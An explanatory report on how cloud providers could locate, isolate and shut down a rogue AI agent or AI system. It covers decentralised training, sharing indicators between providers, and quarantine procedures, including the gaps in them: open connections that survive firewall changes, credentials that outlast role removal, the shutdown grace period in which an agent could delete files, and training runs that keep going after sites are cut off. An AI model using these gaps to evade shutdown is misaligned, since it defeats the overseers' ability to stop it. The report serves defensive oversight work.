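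These results are mostly individual examples, so they don't show how common each problem is. One provider said it skipped a security setting in its rush to get machines to the testers, in which case ordinary customers might have been safer. Either the providers have confirmed fixes or the testers have verified them. Still, 25 companies is a large share of a market with just over 100, and the companies knew SemiAnalysis would examine their clusters.

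The tests also suggest that giving each tenant its own virtual machine would be a fairly cheap improvement, because it provides a second barrier if the container fails. At several providers, the testers broke out of a container but landed inside a virtual machine, which they didn't try to break out of.

Some customers don't share machines with other tenants. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI developers use bare-metal clusters and generally give the GPU cloud only read-only access. The GPU cloud then has only the outside controls available on any bare-metal server.

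### When an intermediary helps

Intermediaries make it harder to connect a machine to a user. A provider that receives a report about an agent run by a reseller's customer has to either wait for the reseller to act or cut off other customers who have done nothing wrong. If the provider waits and the reseller is slow or dishonest, the agent keeps running.

Each intermediary has records and controls that the provider lacks. However, a badly configured dashboard in the SemiAnalysis tests showed GPU use, project names and even resellers' customers. A GPU cloud may therefore hold more information about its resellers' customers than one would expect, although it might not have their real names.

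How much an intermediary helps can depend on where the investigation starts. One tenant on the shared servers was a company that sells access to openly available AI models, partly through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many such companies. If an agent were using one of those models through OpenRouter, an investigator with a flow log from the agent's own machine could see that the machine was contacting OpenRouter. The investigator could then ask OpenRouter to disable the user's key, without having to involve any other company.

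An investigator who started with the GPU cloud would have to go next to the company selling the model and then to OpenRouter. The middle step could be difficult because, if the model company handled 50 requests a second, a report giving the time only to the nearest minute would match 3,000 requests. OpenRouter would need an exact time or a request number to find the right user.

A provider can also put pressure on a reseller that doesn't cooperate. Railway lost at least one business customer because of its outage, when the customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud, so resellers have reason to answer a provider that might suspend them. The provider could give the reseller a short deadline to stop one program and, if the deadline passed, stop only the instance running it. That would affect far fewer people than suspending the account, and the reseller could still look up the user.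 Railway may have lost that ability for several hours when its own systems went down.

If the cloud provider knows whom to contact and the reseller keeps usable records, a reseller like Railway probably makes a workload easier to isolate, because it can stop one program without affecting the others. A reseller that knows only a customer's email address and cryptocurrency payment can still stop the program, but it can do much less to keep the same person from returning under another name.

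This kind of pressure is least effective on a decentralised network. No provider can suspend Akash as a whole, and the owner of one machine can't stop a customer from accepting another owner's bid. An investigator can use the public ledger to find other jobs from the same wallet, but still has to persuade the owner of each machine to stop them.

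## One AI system spread over many sites

Even if every machine owner on a network like Akash agreed to help, an investigator would still need to know what switching off one machine would achieve. Losing one site can halt an AI system, slow it down or barely affect it, depending on how the sites work together.

### Three kinds of distribution

In a tightly joined training run, several data centres train one model and exchange results at every step. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested the approach on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI also planned a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would have about five seconds to process each batch of data and a quarter of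 a second to exchange results, and would need dedicated fibre-optic links with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

No site can start the next step until it has the others' results. Disconnecting one site therefore stops the whole run, at least until the operator reorganises it to work without that site.

In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites combine their results only occasionally. If one site disappears, the others can continue training, but more slowly, because they have less computing power.

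In the third arrangement, an operator puts a copy of a trained model on each of several machines. No further training takes place, and each copy answers requests or runs an agent by itself. The copies may cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board, but each can keep running without the others.

| Arrangement | How often the sites have to communicate | What removing one site does |
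|---|---|---|
| Tightly joined training | Every step, often every few seconds | Stops the run until the operator reorganises it |
| Low-communication training | Typically every few tens of minutes | Slows the run |
| Independent copies of a finished model | Never | Stops that copy only |

Real systems can mix these arrangements. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes INTELLECT-2, a model that learned from its own attempts at problems. More than 800 machines or groups of machines ran copies of the model to produce the attempts, while other machines used the results to improve it. A provider hosting one of the copies would have seen inference, even though the project was training a model. Removing that copy would have had little effect on training, but removing the machines that used the results would have stopped the model from improving.

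### How low-communication training works

Much of this work builds on DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Versions differ in the details, but one round goes roughly like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, called local steps. The original researchers found that 500 local steps made the model only slightly worse.
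3. Each site works out how much every parameter has changed since the round began. These changes are its update.
4. It compresses the update, for example by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds.
5. The sites, or a central coordinator, average the updates and apply the result to the shared model.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model, and the next round begins.

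Suppose three sites start a training round with one parameter at 0.50 and finish with it at 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The changes are −0.06, −0.03 and −0.09, which average −0.06, so in the simplest version every site starts the next round at 0.44. If the third site dropped out before sending its update, the average would be −0.045 and the new value 0.455. The round would still finish, with a slightly different model.

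When sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies wastes some of the training. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

### How much less data the sites exchange

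The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet in late 2024. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), each site trained for 100 local steps, or about 38 minutes, before sending an update. Each update used one byte per parameter instead of four. The table compares this with sending a full update after every step.

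| | Ordinary training | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one update | 10 billion × 4 bytes = 40 GB | 10 billion × 1 byte = 10 GB |
| Updates per 100 steps | 100 | 1 |
| Data sent per 100 steps | 4,000 GB | 10 GB |
| Average rate over 38 minutes | 14 gigabits a second | 35 megabits a second |

INTELLECT-1 therefore needed to send only 1/400th as much data as ordinary training would have. (Averaging involves some extra copying, which would increase both totals by about the same proportion.) The connections between its sites carried at most 4 gigabits a second, so ordinary training would have spent at least 80 seconds exchanging data after every 23 seconds of computing.

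This makes it harder for a provider to find the rest of a system by following heavy traffic from one machine to the next, which is one of its better methods. A 10-gigabyte upload every 38 minutes would still appear in a flow log, but it could be hard to distinguish from many companies' backups.

Each site should still be recognisable as training, because the GPUs within it exchange data at every step as usual. But a classifier that uses data from those GPUs can't detect that machines at another company are training the same model. Ansari also notes that classification becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training over several providers.

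### What developers have trained this way

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed example of one AI system trained across many sites. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds.

They compressed the updates much more than Prime Intellect had. Each update contained one in 64 of the changes and used 14 bits for each instead of 32, which made it about 146 times smaller (64 × 32 ÷ 14). Since participants sent an update once every 30 steps, they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

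*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google tested a newer version of DiLoCo by training a 12-billion-parameter model across its own data centres in four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

The company Macrocosmos tried something harder, splitting a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 parts so that no participant needed enough memory for the whole model (Cruz, *Orion-100B*). Each part ran on three GPUs in different places. Macrocosmos stopped the run because of the cost after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, the run would have needed nearly four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, mentions a demonstration with a 176-billion-parameter model on four computers or groups of computers connected over the internet.

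In another 2026 project, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, contributors competed for 70 days to improve the current best version of a model instead of combining their updates. If a new version was reliably better, it became the starting point for everyone else, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. The contributors had no need to exchange updates during training, so a provider would have had little traffic to link them by.

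| Run | Parameters | Sites | Efficiency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines at once, on three continents | 83–96% of the time spent computing | Finished, on 1 trillion tokens |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants per round, at least 70 in all | 94.5% of the time spent computing | Finished, on 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions | More than 20 times as fast as conventional methods over the same distance | Finished |
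| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 GPUs in five US data centres | About 65% of the training speed of a single data centre | Stopped early |
| Teutonic-I (2026) | 10 billion | Independent contributors | Not comparable | Finished after 70 days |

These models are well behind the leading ones. Covenant-72B performs about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out in 2023. The newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but seems a little dated in 2026.

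The gap in computing is even larger. Covenant-72B took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion operations, or 4.8 × 10²³. According to Epoch AI's figures, Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, took about 1,000 times as many. Seferis and Fist suggest flagging a workload at 10²⁴ operations, about twice what Covenant-72B took, so a provider using that threshold could have missed it even if one customer had done all the training.

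Internet training has been growing quickly, though. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest of these training runs has increased about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is 40 times as many as were needed to train Covenant-72B, but only about 4 per cent of Grok 4's total.

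### The dispute over oversight

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that these methods could make AI harder to oversee and to shut down. They distinguish between distributed training, which one organisation coordinates across several places, and decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers and nobody is in charge. Google's test was distributed training by this definition, so a court or regulator could order Google to stop it.

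Even an openly available model needs specialised chips to run on a large scale, and most of those chips are in large clusters, where authorities can intervene. With decentralised training, if computers around the world could coordinate directly with one another, people might train and run powerful models without giving authorities such a place to intervene. Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training methods also make it easier to split a training run among several providers to stay below a legal threshold.

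Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised. Covenant-72B wasn't either. Its participants all uploaded their updates to storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and a program called a validator chose which updates to use. Someone trying to stop the run could have started with the storage or the validator, without finding all 70 participants.

The main reply to Kryś and colleagues is that the most powerful models will probably still come from sites that are hard to hide. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses, and to connect several only when they can't get enough power in one place. Kryś and colleagues themselves think the largest cloud companies will stay ahead, and point out that low-communication training doesn't reduce the computing a model needs. Averaging wastes some of the work, so the total increases. A developer trying to train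 a leading model in secret would therefore need more chips than usual, the money to buy them, and people to install and maintain them.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulator based on published experiments to examine whether a determined, well-funded developer could train one AI system across many sites to avoid regulation. The broad finding is that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed legal limit on training while keeping each site too small to require registration. Rahman thinks the extra cost makes this unattractive today, but developers might pay it if regulation blocked the alternatives. Rahman acknowledges considerable uncertainty about the exact figures, because the largest simulated runs are far larger than any that developers have completed this way.

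Rahman expects little from limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic. He sees more promise in a registry of who owns AI chips, and in registration rules that consider a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Rahman would combine these with whistleblower programmes, financial investigations and inspections of suspected sites. Most of these measures target the chips, money and people behind a run, so they could work even if no cloud provider recognised the workload.

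On this evidence, secretly training a leading model over the internet seems unlikely in the next few years, mainly because it would take so many chips. The concern about shutdown is harder to dismiss because it also applies to much smaller runs.

### Why partial isolation may not stop a run

Hardware fails so often in large training runs that developers have good reason to design the runs to tolerate lost machines. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, assuming that each chip failed once a year on average. At that rate, one of the chips failed about every 26 seconds.

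| How the chips train | Share of computing time spent on useful work |
|---|---|
| Together, stopping whenever one fails | 27% |
| Together, but able to continue with fewer chips | 58% |
| In eight groups that train independently | 88% |

In the eight-group version, each group, called a learner, trains at its own pace and exchanges pieces of the model with a central program called the syncer. The syncer can continue after receiving pieces from only one learner, and it gives any missing learner a weight of zero in the average. When a learner returns after a long absence, it copies the current model from another learner and rejoins. Douillard reports that training continued even when the researchers deliberately removed whole learners.

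The same design would help a run continue if a provider tried to stop it, because disconnecting a site has much the same effect as a breakdown. Suppose eight equal sites are due to finish a run in 90 days, and a provider permanently disconnects one on the first day. The other seven would need about 103 days (90 × 8 ÷ 7). If the provider disconnected three instead, the remaining five would need 144 days. The operator could shorten either delay by renting replacements.

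Something similar happened to Covenant-72B, although nobody was trying to stop it. Lidin and colleagues had too few participants to finish on schedule, so they extended one stage of training by 13,500 steps, or about a week. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from about 17. The validator had rejected some of the others for poor work, but the rest of those others could replace participants who left.

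Removing many sites at once is more disruptive. When INTELLECT-1 suddenly lost 4 of its 12 machines, Jaghouar and colleagues chose to go back to a saved checkpoint. They lost some progress but still finished the model.

An investigator might achieve more by disconnecting whatever the sites share, which in Google's design is the syncer. The learners don't wait for the syncer, so they would probably keep training without it, but their copies of the model would diverge. However, the syncer runs on ordinary processors, so a provider that searched only its GPU machines would miss it. The operator could also restart it elsewhere from saved data.

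Orion-100B was split into parts, so disconnecting all three GPUs that held the same part would have halted the run until Macrocosmos loaded that part onto another machine. In Google's design, every learner holds the whole model, so if a provider disconnected seven of eight learners, the operator could continue training on the last one, copy the model to new machines or use it unfinished.

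## Sharing indicators to find one workload across several providers

Cloud providers can't search one another's records. If eight companies each hosted one of those learners, the first to find one would have to send the other seven indicators, such as an address or a file hash, to check against their own data.

### What is worth passing on

The table lists five kinds of indicator, roughly in order of how long they stay useful.

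| Indicator | How long it stays useful | Risk to innocent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Minutes to days, unless the report also gives the time | Earlier or later tenants of the address could match |
| File hash | Until someone changes the file | Very little, if the file is rare |
| Access key | Until its owner replaces or cancels it | A stolen key belongs to a victim, and anyone who receives it could use it |
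| Payment card | Often years | The card's owner may be a victim of theft |
| Behaviour pattern | As long as the operator works in the same way | A search means examining many customers' activity |

A second provider doesn't control the first one's addresses, but it can search its traffic records for its own machines that exchanged traffic with them. If the report gives exact times, the search will work for as long as the second provider keeps those records.

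Payment details are hard to compare because providers often store a token from a payment processor in place of the card number, and two processors will give the same card different tokens. The card industry has a separate reference number that stays the same across tokens, so providers would have to exchange that.

*Decaying Indicators of Compromise* (2018), a paper on scoring indicators by age, treats the loss of value as a calculation:

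score = starting score × (1 − (t ÷ τ)^(1/δ))

Here *t* is the time since anyone last saw the indicator in use, τ is the age at which it becomes worthless, and δ controls how steeply the score falls at first. An address that starts at 80 points, with a τ of ten days and a δ of 2, falls to 23 points after five days. A provider could use a much longer τ for a payment card.

### Following a login key to a second provider

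Suppose provider A has cut off an AI agent that attacked a small company. When the operator launched the machine the agent ran on, they uploaded a public key so that anyone holding the matching private key could log in. The public key alone can't be used to log in, so A can safely share it. A wants provider B to check whether any of its customers uploaded the same one.

Nobody seems to have published timings for this kind of request, so the times below are assumptions.

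1. An investigator at A checks that the key didn't come from a public tutorial or a consultant with many clients (2 hours).
2. A's lawyers and managers decide whether it can leave the company (8 hours).
3. A packages the key in STIX, a standard format for threat information, with a start date, an expiry date and a confidence score (5 minutes). STIX has ready-made types for addresses and files but none for login keys, so A and B need to have agreed on one. A should send the whole key, because providers don't all calculate the short "fingerprint" of a key in the same way.
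4. B's software collects the indicator from A's server at its next hourly check (up to 1 hour).
5. The indicator waits for someone at B to look at it (6 hours).
6. B searches the keys its customers have uploaded (10 minutes).
7. An analyst at B examines the matching account (2 hours).
8. B tells A that it found a match. STIX has a record for this, called a sighting, and B can send one without naming the customer.

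B would confirm the match after about 19 hours. Human steps would take 18 of those hours, so faster software would save very little. If A and B had agreed in advance that keys from confirmed attacks need no separate approval, and B reviewed urgent requests immediately, confirmation would take about 5 hours. OpenAI and Hugging Face lost three days in July to a similar delay.

Step 1 often involves removing information too. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a survey of threat intelligence research, explains that raw attack data is unsuitable for immediate sharing because it contains internal addresses, hostnames and other sensitive details. But the most useful identifier in the Hugging Face case was a hostname, and a filter that removed all hostnames would have deleted it.

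A also has to say how widely B may share the indicator. Many organisations use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. Visner (2026) told Congress that the space industry's sharing centre uses it to control who receives its reports. The amber label lets recipients pass information to clients who need to know. One of B's clients could be the agent's operator, so A would do better to choose "amber+strict", which keeps the indicator inside B.

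### What studies of shared feeds have found

Security companies have sold lists of indicators for years. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the lists of two leading vendors. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but their indicators for those groups overlapped by an average of only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent. When an indicator appeared on both lists, one vendor was about a month behind the other on average.

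In *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds*, Griffioen, Booij and Doerr (2020) followed 17 free feeds for 14 months and 7 more for 7 months. They found that most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a feed listed them, and that blocking the listed addresses could cut off many innocent users.

Indicators can also be published at an uneven pace. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) examined indicators connected with six software flaws. Few appeared at first, then the number surged, and then publication continued more slowly for a long time. A provider that searches only once, soon after the first report, could miss most of the indicators that others eventually find.

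Companies try to fill the gaps by buying more feeds. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a study in which defenders used 7.7 sources on average and warns that the extra indicators bring an overwhelming number of false positives.

A 20-day delay would leave only ten days to search Google Cloud's flow logs under the default settings. Direct requests between cloud providers should work better than these feeds, because a provider can take a key or a payment reference from its own records as soon as it has confirmed an attack. But as the low overlap shows, two companies can watch the same attacker and see almost entirely different details, so even with a direct request, B can't conclude from a failed search that the operator isn't there.

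### Who shares what in 2026

| Body | What it shares | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws in leading AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities | Operating among six companies |
| AI-ISAC, a planned US sharing centre | Threats to AI security | Still under discussion in February |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | AI security incidents and near misses | Draft proposal in August |
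| Cyber Threat Alliance | Cyber threat intelligence between companies | Operating, but not specific to AI |
| White House coordination group | Software vulnerabilities, between AI developers and essential services | Announced in July |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, comes closest to what a search across providers would need. Its members are the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google (through Google DeepMind), plus Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They signed a sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *Progress Update* confirms that they have since used it. Neither that update nor the Forum's May brief gives figures for how much they shared or how fast.

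The agreement wasn't designed for finding a customer. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorised access to leading models or manipulate them. A stolen model on rented GPUs fits that definition better than an agent breaking into other companies does, although members can also share information about models acting autonomously. The brief describes information sharing as a continual effort to prevent incidents, and leaves the response to an incident mainly to the affected developer. It doesn't describe a way to ask Amazon to search AWS for a particular workload.

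The Forum also couldn't have connected the companies involved in July's break-in, because Hugging Face and Modal weren't members. It plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers.

Government efforts have moved slowly. The US government's AI Action Plan called for the AI-ISAC in July 2025. Seven months later, an official quoted in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) knew of no completion date. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by the IT industry's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using existing centres. In October, President Trump announced another task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, but *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) notes that the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible role in it.

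*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a proposal backed by more than 120 technology organisations. SAFE would encourage companies to report near misses confidentially and notify others affected by an incident. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told Muncaster that an agent's failures often leave "no signature to match". SAFE could publish detection rules instead of signatures, and a cloud provider could run those rules on its own data.

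In a September advisory on the copying of American AI models, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of spreading their requests across many services so that no single company would see the whole pattern. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell model access compare what they see, which would be closer to a joint search. For now, a provider looking for an AI system would probably have to contact other providers one at a time.

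### Legal protection in the US and Europe

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies that share cyber threat indicators with the government or one another. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the protection extends to antitrust law. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that the act also shields the shared information from public records requests.

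The act has been on short extensions since its original ten-year term ended in September 2025. It lapsed for six weeks that autumn and again for a few days around the start of February 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). As of early December 2026, it was due to expire on 11 December. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026).

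The lapses may have done less damage than expected. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, though the uncertainty might have discouraged companies that hadn't started.

The act's coverage of AI systems is less certain. An agent that breaks into someone's server is clearly a cyber threat, but a runaway system that pays for its GPUs and attacks nobody may not be. In that case, the act might not protect a provider that shared the system's payment details. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but would like Congress to update them.

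In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires member states to let companies, including cloud providers, exchange indicators voluntarily. The directive has no expiry date, but it lacks the American act's antitrust exemption and broad protection from lawsuits. EU data protection law still applies, and network addresses can count as personal data. Under that law, network security is a legitimate reason to process such data, as long as companies use no more than they need.

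### Matching without showing the lists

Customers trust a cloud provider to keep their details secret, and sending its customer list to a competitor would break that trust even if it helped to catch an attacker. Exchanging hashes of details such as IP addresses isn't much safer. IPv4, the older internet addressing system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so a recipient could hash all of them in under a minute and see which ones match.

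Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Suppose company A lists two suspicious payment cards, which a public formula turns into the numbers 5 and 7. Company B's customers use cards that the formula turns into 7 and 9. A chooses 2 as its secret number, and B chooses 3.

1. A raises its numbers to the power of 2 and sends B the results, 25 and 49.
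2. B raises those to the power of 3 and returns 15,625 and 117,649 in the same order.
3. B raises its own numbers to the power of 3 and sends A the results, 343 and 729.
4. A raises those to the power of 2 and gets 117,649 and 531,441.

The number 117,649 appears in both sets, so A knows that B has its second card. The order of the two secret steps doesn't matter, because (7²)³ equals (7³)². With numbers this small, B could take the square root of 25 and find A's other card. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which nobody knows a practical way to reverse the step.

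The method finds only exact matches. If the operator has a new card, or one byte of a file is different, the numbers will have nothing in common. It also can't detect when two customers start their machines in the same unusual pattern, which may be the only link between them. To find that link, A would have to describe the pattern and let B search its own records.

A dishonest participant could also fill its list with guesses to find out who the other company's customers are. Limiting the length of each list would make such guessing much less useful, and a provider investigating one system should need only a few entries anyway.

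Seferis and Fist suggest a simpler precaution, replacing legal names with customer identifiers in the workload reports their method needs. Each customer's identifier would have to be the same at every provider, so a company's registration number would work but a provider's own account number wouldn't.

### Competition law

Competition law restricts what cloud providers can tell each other, because they are rivals. In 2023, Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers could share. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's director, Meserole (2026), was still asking Congress to clarify antitrust and export-control law.

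The current antitrust debate is mostly about whether AI companies could agree to slow the release of new capabilities, not about sharing indicators. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) covers that debate, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. An agreement to delay products could plainly harm customers, but a provider that shares a suspected attacker's public key reveals nothing to rivals about its prices or plans.

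US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller likewise argues that AI companies already have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) favour a new law so that legal uncertainty doesn't deter legitimate work.

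The competition objection seems weak for a single indicator from a confirmed attack. It is stronger for regular reports of large workloads, which could show a provider how much computing its rivals' customers buy. Sending those reports to a regulator instead of to other providers would avoid most of the problem.

### When a mistake spreads

A false match can do more harm once providers share it. Suppose provider A wrongly reports the address of a gateway that many businesses use, and 20 providers each suspend five customers whose machines contacted it. Together they have suspended 100 innocent customers because of A's mistake. The report can also seem independently confirmed, because a provider that receives the address from three others may not realise that all three got it from A.

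Providers can limit the damage by recording where each indicator came from and counting repeated reports from the same source only once. STIX also lets the sender mark an indicator as revoked, though this helps only if recipients check for updates and reverse any actions they took based on the indicator.

The most important safeguard is to treat a match as a reason to investigate. In the login key example, B's analyst spent two hours examining the account before confirming the match. Skipping that step would cut the total from about 5 hours to 3, but B would rely entirely on A's judgement about a customer A had never seen.

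## Stopping a workload while keeping the evidence

Once an analyst confirms that an account is running the AI system, the provider has to stop the system. Deleting the machine is quick but erases its memory, which may hold passwords to the system's other accounts or the addresses of its other copies.

### Five ways to stop a workload

Providers use different names for similar actions. Google Cloud "suspends" an instance where AWS "hibernates" it, and "deletes" an instance where AWS "terminates" it. The table draws on Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances* and AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes*. The row on suspending an account describes what happened to Railway in May.

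| Action | Running programs | Memory | Disks | Credentials | Other users of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the instance | End | Lost | Local and main disks deleted by default | Copies held elsewhere may still work | Unaffected |
| Stop the instance | End | Lost | Separate disks kept; AWS erases local disks, while Google can keep them | Copies held elsewhere may still work | Unaffected |
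| Pause the instance | Freeze | Saved to disk | Same as for stopping | Copies held elsewhere may still work | Unaffected |
| Suspend the account | Ended | Probably lost | Kept, but out of reach at first | Account access blocked; keys to other companies' services probably still work | All cut off |
| Quarantine the instance | Continue without a network | Kept while the machine runs | Kept | Revoked as a separate step | Affected only if they share its credentials or network |

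Pausing is often unavailable for AI workloads, although it looks like the best choice because it freezes the programs and saves the memory. Google Cloud doesn't let customers suspend an instance with a GPU or one of Google's own TPU chips. It also excludes bare-metal machines, confidential machines and any instance with more than 208 gigabytes of memory, according to *Menangguhkan atau melanjutkan instance Compute Engine*, from the Indonesian edition of its manual.

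According to AWS's *Prerequisites for EC2 instance hibernation*, customers have to enable hibernation when they launch a machine and can't add it later. AWS also requires a Linux machine to have less than 150 gibibytes of memory (about 161 gigabytes). The machine's own operating system saves the memory, so the attempt can fail. According to AWS's *Hibernate an Amazon EC2 instance*, a machine that can't hibernate shuts down normally, which would erase the memory investigators were trying to save.

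These are the controls the companies give their customers, and their own staff may have better ones. NVIDIA documents a way to suspend machines that use virtual GPUs, though support depends on the hypervisor, the GPU software and the customer's operating system. This wouldn't help with most of Google Cloud's GPU workloads, which use a whole chip.

Stopping a machine can also give its programs some warning. Google Cloud normally sends the operating system a shutdown signal and waits up to 120 seconds, during which an agent could delete files or send a last message. Whoever stops the machine can skip this wait. Resetting the machine gives no warning, but it wipes the memory and immediately restarts the machine, perhaps with the agent still on it.

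### The steps of a quarantine

NIST (2024), the US standards agency, uses the term "forensic readiness" for the ability to collect digital evidence quickly and cheaply by dealing with known obstacles in advance. For a cloud provider, this includes agreeing on the order of quarantine steps before it needs them. The steps below combine several AWS procedures with general forensic practice. In this example, an AI agent and its model are running on one rented server with two GPUs.

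1. Responders record the machine's account, addresses, network rules, disks and permissions. AWS usually gives a stopped machine a new public address when it restarts, so the address that led them there could otherwise disappear. AWS's automated containment procedure also saves the existing network rules, so that responders can restore them if they have the wrong machine.
2. They protect the machine from deletion. AWS's termination protection blocks deletion through its console, command line and programming interface. Responders should also check that the main disk would survive if something else deleted the machine.
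3. They restrict the network, usually by giving the machine firewall rules that allow no traffic in or out.
4. They revoke its credentials, starting with the role that lets the machine use the customer's other cloud resources.
5. They capture the memory, including the memory on the GPUs.
6. They copy the disks.
7. They log who handled each piece of evidence, from the first step onwards. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe the usual practice: hash the evidence on collection, store it where nobody can alter it, and record every transfer.

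AWS's own procedures differ in what they do before isolating a machine. A procedure on AWS's security blog removes the machine's role and gathers information from its operating system before isolating it. Another AWS procedure copies the main disk and isolates the machine only after the copy finishes. AWS's *Automate incident response and forensics* describes a workflow that captures both memory and disks first.

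A fully isolated machine can't send its memory to investigators, which is a practical reason to collect the memory first. But the AI system stays online while they copy the memory. To get around this, Alert Logic, a security company, suggests letting investigators log in from one chosen machine and blocking every connection that the suspect machine tries to start.

### Connections and credentials that keep working

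A new firewall rule may not close connections that are already open. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, a security group (AWS's term for a machine's firewall rules) tracks many connections and lets them continue after a rule change until they time out. By default, connections on AWS's sixth generation of server hardware time out after 350 seconds without traffic. The default is five days on most other machines, including the P6e-GB200, which uses some of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. If an agent kept using an open connection to its model, that connection would never time out.

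Responders can use a network ACL, a second kind of firewall that immediately breaks existing connections. But an ACL covers a whole subnet (a section of the customer's network), so it could cut off unrelated machines too.

AWS's containment procedure moves the machine to temporary rules that allow all traffic, then to rules that contain it. This is probably because AWS generally doesn't track connections under rules that allow everything, so existing connections break as soon as the second set of rules applies. The temporary rules could briefly expose the machine to more traffic than before. AWS tracks connections through some services whatever the rules are, including the gateways that let machines share an address, so these connections may survive the change. Responders should check that the traffic has stopped.

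Even then, the machine can send name look-ups to AWS's own DNS server, because security groups don't apply to that traffic. Blocking these look-ups requires a separate DNS firewall.

Removing the machine's role should stop it from getting new temporary credentials, but the ones it already has may work until they expire, even if the agent uses them from another machine. Responders need to check when those credentials expire and whether the provider can cancel them sooner. They should also look for keys to other companies' services, which the provider can't revoke.

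### Software that replaces missing machines

Many customers use software that manages a group of identical machines. If a machine stops responding, the software can delete it and launch another from the same template. A quarantined machine looks much like a broken one, so the software could destroy the evidence and restart the AI system within minutes.

For this reason, AWS's disk-copying procedure first checks whether the machine is in such a group. If it is, responders have to remove the machine and stop the group from launching a replacement. They should also keep the template, because it shows which disk image and permissions each new machine receives.

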